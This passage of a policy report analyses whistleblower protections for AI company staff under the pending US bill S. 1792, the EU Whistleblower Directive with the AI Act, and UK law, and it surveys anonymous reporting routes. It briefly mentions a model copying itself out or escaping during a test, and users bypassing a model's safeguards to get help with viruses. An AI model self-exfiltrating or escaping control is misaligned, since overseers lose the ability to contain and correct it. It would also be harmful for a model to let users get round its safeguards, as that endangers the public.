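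The phrase gives a company a chance to fix a problem and makes it harder for employees to claim protection for simply disagreeing with a careful decision. But since an employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons, these benefits seem modest compared with the phrase's drawbacks.

### Who may receive a report

S. 1792 would protect staff who report to the US attorney general, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Naming Congress would settle a doubt left by SB 53, which doesn't make clear whether a senator counts as a federal authority. S. 1792 would also protect staff who report to a supervisor or to anyone at the company whom they reasonably believe can investigate or act, and those who testify or assist in an official investigation.

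S. 1792 would not protect reports to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if internal or official reports had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, but never if they disclosed classified information. They call protection for employees who go directly to the public unprecedented in American law. That is true of the main federal statutes for private companies, but federal law already protects some such disclosures by government workers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain flights, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. S. 1792 borrows its danger standard from the law that covered the air marshal, but not that law's protection for disclosures to the press.

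### How a complaint would work

A dismissed researcher would start at the Labor Department and could later move to court. The bill borrows most of the procedure from a federal law that protects aviation workers:

1. She files a complaint with the department, which notifies her employer.
2. She shows that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, as under SB 53.
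3. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe her, the aviation procedure lets it order the company to take her back before a final decision.
4. If the department has made no final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to let courts issue orders that protect whistleblowers while a case continues. The third step already offers something similar, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure. Expressly giving courts the power to protect whistleblowers during a case would remove that doubt.

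Researchers could misunderstand the time limits in S. 1792. Supporters describe a limit of six years from the retaliation, or three years from the discovery of important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. These limits apply to the lawsuit in step four, which a researcher can bring only after she has complained to the department. The aviation law gives workers 90 days to make that complaint, and S. 1792 doesn't set a different deadline. A researcher who read about the six years and waited until spring to challenge an October dismissal might lose her claim. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence with a longer deadline, as it did in Sarbanes-Oxley, which allows 180 days.

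A researcher who won would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees and expert witness costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. The bill includes no reward for reporting and no separate fine for the company.

No contract could waive these rights, and no employer could require arbitration or mediation before a whistleblower sought relief. Sayidali and colleagues take this to mean that a company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against someone who made a protected report. That is the natural reading, but the bill is less explicit than the 2016 trade-secret immunity. A court would have to decide that suing a former employee for breach of contract is retaliation.

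The table compares S. 1792 with the existing federal laws.

| | Whose staff it covers | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who can receive a report | Where a claim starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806** | Public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | No | Federal agencies, Congress, people at work with authority | Labor Department |
| **Dodd-Frank** | Public and private companies | No | The SEC | Federal court |
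| **Contractor statutes** | Companies with federal contracts or grants | Yes, but the necessary link to a contract is unclear | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, responsible managers | The agency's inspector general |
| **S. 1792 (pending)** | Nearly any employer; includes former staff and independent contractors | Yes, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Federal officials, Congress, people at work with authority | Labor Department |

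### Three gaps in the pending bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but identify three gaps that would remain if Congress passed them.

The bills would help a whistleblower fight a non-disclosure agreement after she had spoken, but they would not penalise a company for making her sign it. An employee who believed the agreement was enforceable might therefore still stay silent. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem in securities law, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy it.

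Copying the rule's wording might not be enough. The SEC has its own enforcement staff and can open a case before anyone is harmed. Under S. 1792, the Labor Department would act when someone complained of retaliation, and an employee silenced by a contract would be unlikely to complain. Congress would need to give some agency the power to inspect contracts and impose fines. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A similar penalty for silencing agreements would be far harder for companies to ignore than the sums the SEC has usually collected.

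S. 1792 covers people whom a company pays, but some outside testers of frontier models are unpaid academics or work for independent organisations. A researcher at such an organisation might discover that a developer had left an alarming result out of its published report. Although the developer can't fire her, it can cut off her access to its models and stop working with her employer.

Gitau and colleagues would extend the law to anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They cite *Lawson* as a precedent, but the comparison is imperfect because the workers in that case sued their own employers, while an outside tester needs protection from a company that has never employed her. Reinstatement and back pay would not help her, so the most useful remedy would be an order restoring her access. Developers could reasonably object if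 such an order stopped them from removing a tester who had abused that access.

S. 1792 does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether "back pay" includes it. Gitau and colleagues cite a self-reported median of about $557,000 for an Anthropic engineer's total pay, of which equity makes up between 44% and 57%. An engineer on that pay who was out of work for two years would lose about $1.1 million. If a court counted only cash as back pay and doubled it, she would receive between about $960,000 and $1.25 million, which is roughly what she lost.

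If the company also takes $3 million of equity that has already vested, the same award would cover only 23% to 30% of her loss. A court could probably order the company to return the equity, as compensation or as another appropriate remedy, and Gitau and colleagues think the bill likely allows this. But few people would want to risk most of their savings on how a judge might read the bill, since judges have often treated the value of equity as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages.

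Sayidali and colleagues propose that Congress name the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a less complete amendment, which would add equity to the definition of back pay. It might not help someone whose company excluded her from a tender offer without taking her shares, because she would have lost the chance to sell them rather than any pay.

Gitau and colleagues also note that staff on work visas may lose the right to live in the United States if they lose their jobs. A court that orders reinstatement two years later can't easily undo that. Gitau and colleagues suggest giving these staff temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. The risk of having to leave the country seems as serious a deterrent as the loss of equity.

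### The case against a broad danger standard

Companies that object to protecting reports of dangers that break no law have a reasonable practical worry. An engineer who expects a bad performance review could email her manager about a dangerous model. If the company later dismissed her, it might have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the email. Her concern might also be sincere. More than 1,100 AI company staff signed a statement in July 2026 that described a real risk of losing control, and if a general fear were enough, almost any of them could claim protection.

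A second objection is that courts are poorly equipped to judge the danger. A jury might have to decide whether a developer responded "appropriately" to a test that experts interpret differently. A company that feared such a trial might keep underperforming employees or delay harmless releases, which would hurt the public as well as the company. S. 1792 would also apply to nearly every employer that uses AI, so these disputes would not be limited to a few rich developers.

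Sayidali and colleagues answer that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" has a long history in the law for government employees. That history is more useful than they suggest, because courts have limited what the phrase covers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the chief of the US Park Police had said publicly that she had too few officers. A federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A harm that could occur only under speculative conditions does not qualify.

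This test would exclude many vague complaints. The engineer with the bad review would need to identify a particular danger that was reasonably likely and reasonably near. Forecasts of human extinction would probably fail on likelihood and timing, though not on severity. Critics therefore overstate how many people the test would protect, and some supporters wrongly present it as an answer to the fears that AI staff most often express.

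Congress could instead use a numerical threshold, as California did. A threshold gives companies a clearer rule, but it does little to protect an employee who sees a serious danger and cannot estimate how many people it would kill. For reports to officials, the older standard seems better, because an official can decline to act if the employee is wrong.

### Rival bills and pre-emption

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress regards as essential and passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the improvement may be small or non-existent.

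The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft on AI policy, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest of the three proposals but find the same gaps in all of them.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create new federal duties, and staff could report violations of them under S. 1792 if Congress passed both bills. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the original bill, and Trahan was revising it in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The roundup does not list whistleblower protection among the changes.

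The original dispute over such bills is about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Under Trahan's revision, the FRONTIER Act would displace only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte, who also co-sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had not agreed to the changes.

Pre-emption could weaken whistleblower protection even if Congress changed no whistleblower law. Most California employees can report a breach of SB 53 because the state's general whistleblower statute covers breaches of any law. If a federal act removed the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, that statute would remain, but those employees would have no breach to report. Trahan's version looks safer, although it may be hard to say which of two laws is stricter. For example, SB 53 gives companies longer than New York does to report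 an incident, but it requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates. S. 1792 contains no pre-emption clause, so a researcher in California could probably use both state and federal protection.

In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order. It told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" laws, and to consider withholding some federal funds from states that kept them. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). An order cannot repeal SB 53, but a court that agreed with a federal challenge could stop California from enforcing it.

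### Where the bills stood at the start of December

S. 1792 has had support from both parties since three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025. Later that year, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, could promote the bill but not schedule a committee vote on it.

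In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Its article calls the September move an attempt, which suggests that a senator objected, but it does not name one or give a reason.

That left the defence bill as the more promising route. The whistleblower amendment had been proposed, but on 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's final text. By then, much of the public argument was about exports of AI chips to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, and Lau and colleagues' account of the negotiations does not mention the whistleblower amendment.

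Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also preparing a separate AI safety bill. In early September, sources told the news site Semafor that it was the only viable option before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Klobuchar is an original sponsor of S. 1792, but the new bill would not necessarily include its protections.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January will have to start again with a new number and a new committee referral. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Coons, Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, the three Democrats who introduced S. 1792, will be in the majority, and Grassley will no longer chair his committee. If the sponsors reintroduce the bill, they could also correct the filing deadline and reconsider the words "failure to appropriately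 respond".

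## What do EU and UK law protect?

Unlike the main US statutes for private companies, EU and UK law both protect some whistleblowers who go to the press. EU law covers breaches of particular EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. UK law also covers dangers to health or safety, even when no law is broken. Neither gives much protection to researchers in California, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

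### How the AI Act came under the Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, lists the areas of law it covers, which include product safety, nuclear safety, public health, privacy and network security, but not AI. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act.

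Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had already opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act, but until that date the Directive did not automatically protect people who used the tool from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An earlier report might still have qualified for protection if the conduct also broke a rule in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety.

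An official statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* leaves it slightly unclear whether the report or the breach must come after 2 August. This would matter to an employee who reported in September that her company had hidden an incident in June. The date of the report seems the better reading, because the Directive's test is what a whistleblower believed when she reported.

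The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change Article 87. But it postponed many duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an employee who finds that such a system falls short of those duties has no infringement to report. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025.

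The Directive works through national laws, which vary in quality. In their 2025 guide to the Directive for AI staff, Koivula and Koch note that every member state had passed such a law by July 2025. But the Commission had found in 2024 that several countries needed to improve theirs, including the protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws.

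### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive covers nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work. This includes employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders, board members and volunteers. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation because of the report.

The Directive protects outside testers better than any of the US laws do. A whistleblower can report a breach at another organisation that she deals with through her work, so an employee of an evaluation company could report the developer whose model she tests. The protection also covers the company she works for, and the Directive counts early termination of a contract for services as retaliation. A developer that responded by cancelling the evaluation company's contract could therefore be breaking the law.

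Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Member states must encourage people to use these channels first, but a whistleblower can go straight to a public authority. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six if it can justify the delay.

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch expected reports to national authorities to get the strongest protection, and those authorities would then pass cases on to the Commission. The Directive's text gives little support for that distinction, since it protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national ones. Their caution makes more sense as a point about enforcement, because a national court would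 still decide whether an employer had retaliated.

### When a whistleblower can go to the public

A whistleblower who discloses a breach to the public keeps her protection in any of these situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage.
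- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or probably achieve nothing, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

The exception for imminent danger could matter a great deal in AI. Once a company publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, nobody can recall the copies. An employee who reasonably believed that such a planned release would violate the AI Act could tell a newspaper without first telling anyone else. Koivula and Koch caution that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently and often treat such disclosure as a last resort.

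The danger has to come from a breach, however. The Directive does not protect a researcher who warns the public that a lawful race to build superintelligence may kill everyone, even though that damage would be irreversible.

### Proving retaliation, and escaping secrecy terms

The Directive makes retaliation easier to prove than California's SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a dismissed safety tester must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. Under the Directive, she only has to show that she made a qualifying report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it acted on "duly justified grounds".

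An employer can still win by showing that it dismissed the whistleblower for serious misconduct. Unlike SB 53, the Directive does not require "clear and convincing" evidence from the employer, so national law determines how strong the employer's proof must be.

The Directive also protects a whistleblower from liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret, if she meets its conditions and reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. This protection can cover a disclosure to a newspaper, which the US trade-secret immunity does not. She is not liable for obtaining the evidence either, unless she committed a separate crime such as hacking to get it. An employer cannot use a contract to waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

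### What counts as a breach by a frontier developer

EU law reaches many dangers indirectly, because the AI Act gives developers a duty to deal with them. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities could cause serious harm at large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then:

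- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

The duty to mitigate could protect the employee in LawAI's example, whose company knowingly releases a model that can help users make a biological weapon. In the EU, she could report that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The company might reply that its safeguards were adequate, but to keep her protection she would only have to prove that she had reasonable grounds for believing they were not.

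Reports of dangers that arise before a model's release are less clearly protected. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether staff could report risks that come solely from a company's internal use of a model. An unreleased model that escapes during a test may therefore fall outside the Act. However, the duty to mitigate expressly includes risks from a model's development. The Directive also protects reports of breaches that are "very likely to occur", which should help an employee who knows that the company has scheduled an unsafe release.

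A serious incident, as the Act defines it, is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines that run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

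| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, so breaking the Code does not automatically breach the Act. But a signatory that took two months to report a death would struggle to argue that it had avoided undue delay, so the Code gives staff a more definite standard to cite.

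The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture also include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. This is broader than the Directive in one respect, since the information need not show a breach, but it is much weaker. The practices are only examples, and the AI Act itself contains no matching duty to staff, so a researcher whose employer ignored them would probably have nothing to enforce.

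### Is an employee in San Francisco covered?

The EU Whistleblower Directive probably does not protect an ordinary employee in San Francisco with a Californian contract, even if she discovered the breach and everyone responsible for it works in her building. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is, but Koivula and Koch read the Directive as covering only working relationships governed by EU law. On their reading, it covers an American who works in Dublin under a US contract and someone in San Francisco with an Irish contract.

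She can still send her evidence to the AI Office, which could use it against the company. If her employer then dismissed her, she would need a US law to protect her, and California's general whistleblower statute does not cover breaches of EU law. She would be safer if the same conduct also broke SB 53 and she reported it to California's attorney general. Her non-disclosure agreement also puts her at risk, because an American court does not have to apply the Directive's rules on secrecy.

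The Code's promise not to retaliate has no such geographical limit. An employee in San Francisco could cite it to embarrass a company that had signed the Code, but she could not use it to get her job back.

### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, so most of its British staff rely on the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which added whistleblower protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a cover-up, or a danger to anyone's health or safety, whether past, present or "likely". The danger doesn't have to break a law, threaten a minimum number of people or come from a particular type of technology.

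This is the broadest protection for reports of danger in any of the main laws that apply to frontier AI staff, but it has limits. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted the statute's word "likely" as more probable than not. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe could still meet that test, because people need only be likely to be *endangered*, not killed, and a one-in-ten chance of death is a danger by any ordinary standard. No court seems to have decided how the test applies to forecasts about AI.

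A warning can also be too vague to be protected. In *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required a disclosure to contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing the alleged failure. A test result would meet that standard, but a statement that the company is gambling with people's lives probably wouldn't.

Unusually, British law can also protect workers who report breaches of foreign law. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a report can qualify for protection wherever the failure occurs and whichever country's law applies to it. A researcher in London could therefore be protected if she told her employer that it had broken the EU AI Act or California's SB 53.

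The protection covers employees, agency workers and some contractors. Unlike the Directive, it generally leaves out job applicants. A disclosure loses protection if making it is a crime, which could affect researchers who handle classified information when working with the government.

The conditions become stricter as a worker moves further from her employer:

1. **Her employer or a lawyer.** She needs only the reasonable belief described above, and for legal advice even less.
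2. **A "prescribed person".** This is a regulator or other body that ministers have put on an official list. She must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that her information and any allegation are substantially true.
3. **Anyone else, including a journalist.** She must also not be acting for personal gain. She must have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably expect retaliation if she did. If no prescribed person covers the matter, a reasonable fear that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence is enough instead. Finally, going to that recipient must be reasonable in all the circumstances.
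4. **Anyone else, when the failure is exceptionally serious.** She can skip the earlier report and doesn't need to fear retaliation or concealment. The tests of truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply.

The Act does not define "exceptionally serious", so a tribunal would decide. A danger of mass death is a strong candidate.

Any contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The secrecy terms that frustrated Google DeepMind's London staff in November therefore cannot prevent a disclosure that meets these conditions. They can still stop staff from using confidential information to discuss AI risks more generally, which is closer to what the staff asked for. A researcher considering a newspaper interview also has to predict whether a tribunal will find the interview reasonable, because that determines whether the term binds her.

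If her employer retaliates, UK law gives her less help with proof than the Directive would. An employee with less than two years' service normally has to show that her disclosure was the main reason for her dismissal. She has seven days after her job ends to ask for an order that keeps her on the payroll until the hearing. If she wins, her compensation has no upper limit.

### Does any UK body take reports about AI safety?

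Probably no prescribed person has AI safety as its remit. The government's list, *Whistleblowing* (2023), includes Ofcom, the communications regulator, and tells workers to check that they have chosen the right body for their issue. The data protection regulator could receive a report about misuse of personal data. The nearest match for a report that a model might kill people may be the Health and Safety Executive, which handles dangers to the public from work activities, but assessing whether a model can design a pathogen would be unusual work for it.

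Ministers added new bodies to the list on 2 June 2026 and revised the remits of others, according to the update history of *Whistleblowing*. The government's notice of the change does not mention AI. The new entries probably do not cover frontier models, because the UK has no regulator for them. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models but has no statutory power to stop a release.

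The gap also affects reports to Members of Parliament, who are on the list only for matters within another listed body's remit. A researcher who told her MP about a dangerous model might therefore have to meet the stricter conditions for disclosures to a newspaper. Those conditions might also apply to a report to the EU's AI Office, which is not a prescribed person in the UK, although a tribunal would probably find it more reasonable to approach a regulator than a reporter.

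### A London researcher tells a newspaper

Suppose a researcher in London tests a model that her company plans to release in two weeks. She finds that users who bypass its safeguards get expert help in making a virus more infectious. She tells her manager, who says the release will go ahead. She then describes the result to a newspaper, unpaid, and the company dismisses her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

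The content of her disclosure probably qualifies. A test result is specific information, and she can reasonably believe that releasing the model would endanger people, even if the release is lawful. She doesn't have to show that anyone will die. The company might argue that very few users would misuse the model, but one capable user could be enough.

Because she had already told her employer, the dispute would mostly be about whether it was reasonable to go to a newspaper. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* requires a tribunal to consider how serious the failure is, whether it is likely to continue or happen in future, and what the employer did about the earlier report, all of which favour her. The tribunal must also consider who received the information and whether she followed any authorised company procedure. She had two weeks, but she spoke to her manager only once and never tried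 the company's whistleblowing channel or its board. She could answer that a company with a release date was unlikely to investigate in time.

The details she gave the reporter would also matter. A tribunal could see why the public needed to know that the safeguards fail and that the model helps with viruses. But if she also handed over the prompts and the model's answers, the company could argue that she had created the danger she was warning about.

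In an encouraging 2025 decision, an employment tribunal ruled for Josie Stewart, a British civil servant who had lost her job after giving the BBC information about the government's withdrawal from Afghanistan. The tribunal found it reasonable for her to go to the national broadcaster, partly because ministers or others had already made relevant information public. The AI researcher's case would be harder in that respect, because her test result would still be secret. The ruling also does not bind other tribunals.

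She would have a good chance if she had used the company's procedure first and had limited what she revealed. If she had told nobody before going to the newspaper, she could argue that the danger was exceptionally serious, but she would still have to explain why she had not approached anyone who could stop the release.

If she worked in Paris, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the release would breach the AI Act, most likely the duty to mitigate systemic risks. If she had them, the imminent danger could justify going straight to the newspaper, and the Directive has no separate test of whether a newspaper was a reasonable choice. She would therefore be better off in London if the release was lawful, but probably better off in Paris if it wasn't.

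### Proposals for reform

No published judgment appears to have applied the Directive or the UK Act to a warning about catastrophic AI risk. That is unsurprising in the EU, where Article 87 had been in force for only four months by early December 2026. The Directive required the Commission to review its effects by December 2025 and consider extending it to more areas of law. Such an extension would not protect someone who reports a danger that breaches no EU rule, unless the EU also changed the definition of a breach.

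British critics focus on whether anyone investigates the warning. In written evidence published by the UK Parliament, they point out that an employment tribunal can rule on how an employer treated a whistleblower but cannot investigate what she disclosed. If the employer does not investigate either, no legal mechanism forces anyone to do so. The London researcher could therefore win her case a year later without anyone having examined the model. The critics add that claimants get no legal aid and often face well-funded legal teams alone.

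The Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer's Protection for Whistleblowing Bill of 2022 would have created an Office of the Whistleblower with power to direct investigations and order compensation, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Such an office would need technical staff or help from the AI Security Institute to handle a report about a frontier model.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that having an agency with the power to act on reports matters at least as much as protecting whistleblowers. The EU comes closer than the UK to having such an agency. Its AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and its source code, and, on the Commission's behalf, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The UK would need new legislation to give any body similar powers over frontier models.

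A smaller change would be to make the AI Security Institute a prescribed person, which ministers could do by order, without a new Act of Parliament. An order laid on 1 May 2026 gave that status to the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security guards, about a month later, as described in the Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). The Institute still could not block a release, but a researcher could show its experts a dangerous test result without first meeting the conditions for talking to a newspaper.

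## How can a researcher report outside the company without exposing dangerous information?

A researcher who wants to report a danger outside her company has to decide whom to tell and how much evidence to share. Telling more people puts more pressure on the company but also makes the evidence more likely to reach someone who would misuse it. The table lists the main routes, from the most private to the most public.

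| Who receives the report | Can she stay anonymous? | What may follow | Main risk to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | Yes, to everyone else | Advice, then perhaps a report to an agency | Legal fees |
| A support organisation | Yes | An expert's opinion, a referral, sometimes money | A badly worded question identifies her |
| A regulator | Yes in the EU; less certain in California | Questions, then perhaps an investigation | Her employer works out who reported |
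| A member or committee of Congress | Only if the office agrees to protect her name | A letter to the company or a hearing | The office publishes what she sent |
| A journalist | Yes, if the reporter agrees | A story, if the reporter can confirm it | Her employer traces her, and the law may not protect her |
| The public | Rarely, if she wants people to believe her | Press attention and a reply from the company | Dismissal or a lawsuit over a statement she can't take back |

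### Starting with a lawyer

Kodama and Chen tell AI company staff that consulting a lawyer first, even before using an internal channel, can help ensure that the law protects their report. A lawyer must keep a client's confidences, and federal trade-secret immunity can cover what the client reveals. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a lawyer can also help a client stay anonymous when dealing with an agency, and can consult technical experts under the same legal privilege. An outside expert could therefore examine the actual evidence without the researcher making it public. A careful lawyer would still ask for a description before accepting any files, because a law office is a poor place to store material such as instructions for making a pathogen.

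AIWI puts the legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. Some lawyers take clear-cut fraud or securities cases for 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers. If a danger breaks no law, the government has nothing to recover, so a researcher who reports it would probably need free legal help or a grant.

The Signals Network and Psst, a nonprofit for insiders at technology companies, provide free legal advice in many countries and can also pay for security, mental health care and living expenses during a case. A third group, LASST, has run a fund for the legal costs of AI safety whistleblowers in the United States. AIWI's *LASST* page invites applications, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* listed the fund as inactive in April 2026, so it may no longer take cases.

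### Asking an expert without naming the employer

A researcher who doesn't know whether what she has seen is alarming or routine can ask experts through AIWI's *Third Opinion* without revealing her name, her employer or any confidential information. She submits a question through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. AIWI helps her reword it, recruits experts with no ties to her employer and passes their answers back. The process can take several weeks. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

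In AIWI's example, an employee notices that his company doesn't publish its model test results. He first asks whether "my lab" should publish them. Rewording turns this into a question that someone at almost any AI company could have asked: which factors should decide whether a company publishes such results, and what have leading companies done before?

However, an expert who is asked a general question can give only a general answer. He can say what result on a bioweapons test would worry him, but not whether the researcher's own test was sound. AIWI doesn't guarantee complete anonymity or a correct answer, and an answer that takes several weeks won't help if the release is days away. Under OpenAI's policy, even asking the question over an unapproved channel could count as misconduct.

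If the answers don't reassure her, AIWI refers her to lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing. Where the law allows, it also introduces the lawyers to the experts, so they don't have to find someone who understands the technical problem.

### Waiting for a second whistleblower

Few people want to be the first to report a concern. Psst runs an encrypted online storage service, the Safe, where an insider can leave a document or describe a concern and decide later what to do about it. The insider can ask to see a lawyer as soon as possible, usually within five days, or only if someone else submits a related report. The Safe matches reports by company and area of work, which are not encrypted. When two reports match, Psst's lawyers decrypt them and contact each person separately, without revealing the other's identity.

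This still requires trust in Psst. As TIME points out, a lawyer holds the decryption key, so an adversary could sue to get it.

*Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes prototypes that would reduce the need for trust. The lab designed a system that encrypts each report and splits it into fragments held on separate servers. If the threshold is three reports, for example, the servers release the fragments to the chosen recipient only when a third report arrives about the same company and issue.

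The lab also built ways for a whistleblower to prove where she works without giving her name. In one, she uses her work email address to send an innocent-looking grocery list that contains a unique code. Email systems attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages, and a server checks it to confirm that the message came from the company. Her employer sees only a grocery list, although a security team that knew about the method could start looking for such emails.

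Matching suits widespread misconduct better than catastrophic risk. Hundreds of people may know that a company makes its staff sign unlawful contracts, but perhaps only one tester has seen a model's worst result on a weapons test. If she waits for a match, her report could stay sealed until after the model's release. A match also shows only that people chose the same label, so three reports marked "AI safety" at a large developer might concern three unrelated problems.

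### Official channels in Europe and California

The EU's AI Office has the best-designed official channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model. Senders can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They can then log in to a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. This is useful for technical reports, because an official who doesn't understand a test result can ask about it. People with no such connection can use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they have to identify themselves.

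California has two channels for outside reports, neither designed for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The first is the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which dates from 2004. In a notice, the California Department of Industrial Relations tells workers to call the hotline about violations of the law or of a company's duties to its investors and employees. Under SB 53, covered employees can also use it to report catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken.

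The attorney general refers calls to "the appropriate government authority", but there may be no such authority when the danger is lawful. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.7*, officials must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, so LawAI slightly overstates the problem when it says that California doesn't require its outside channels to protect confidentiality. But the caller needs protection most later, when an investigation starts and her employer begins to wonder who called.

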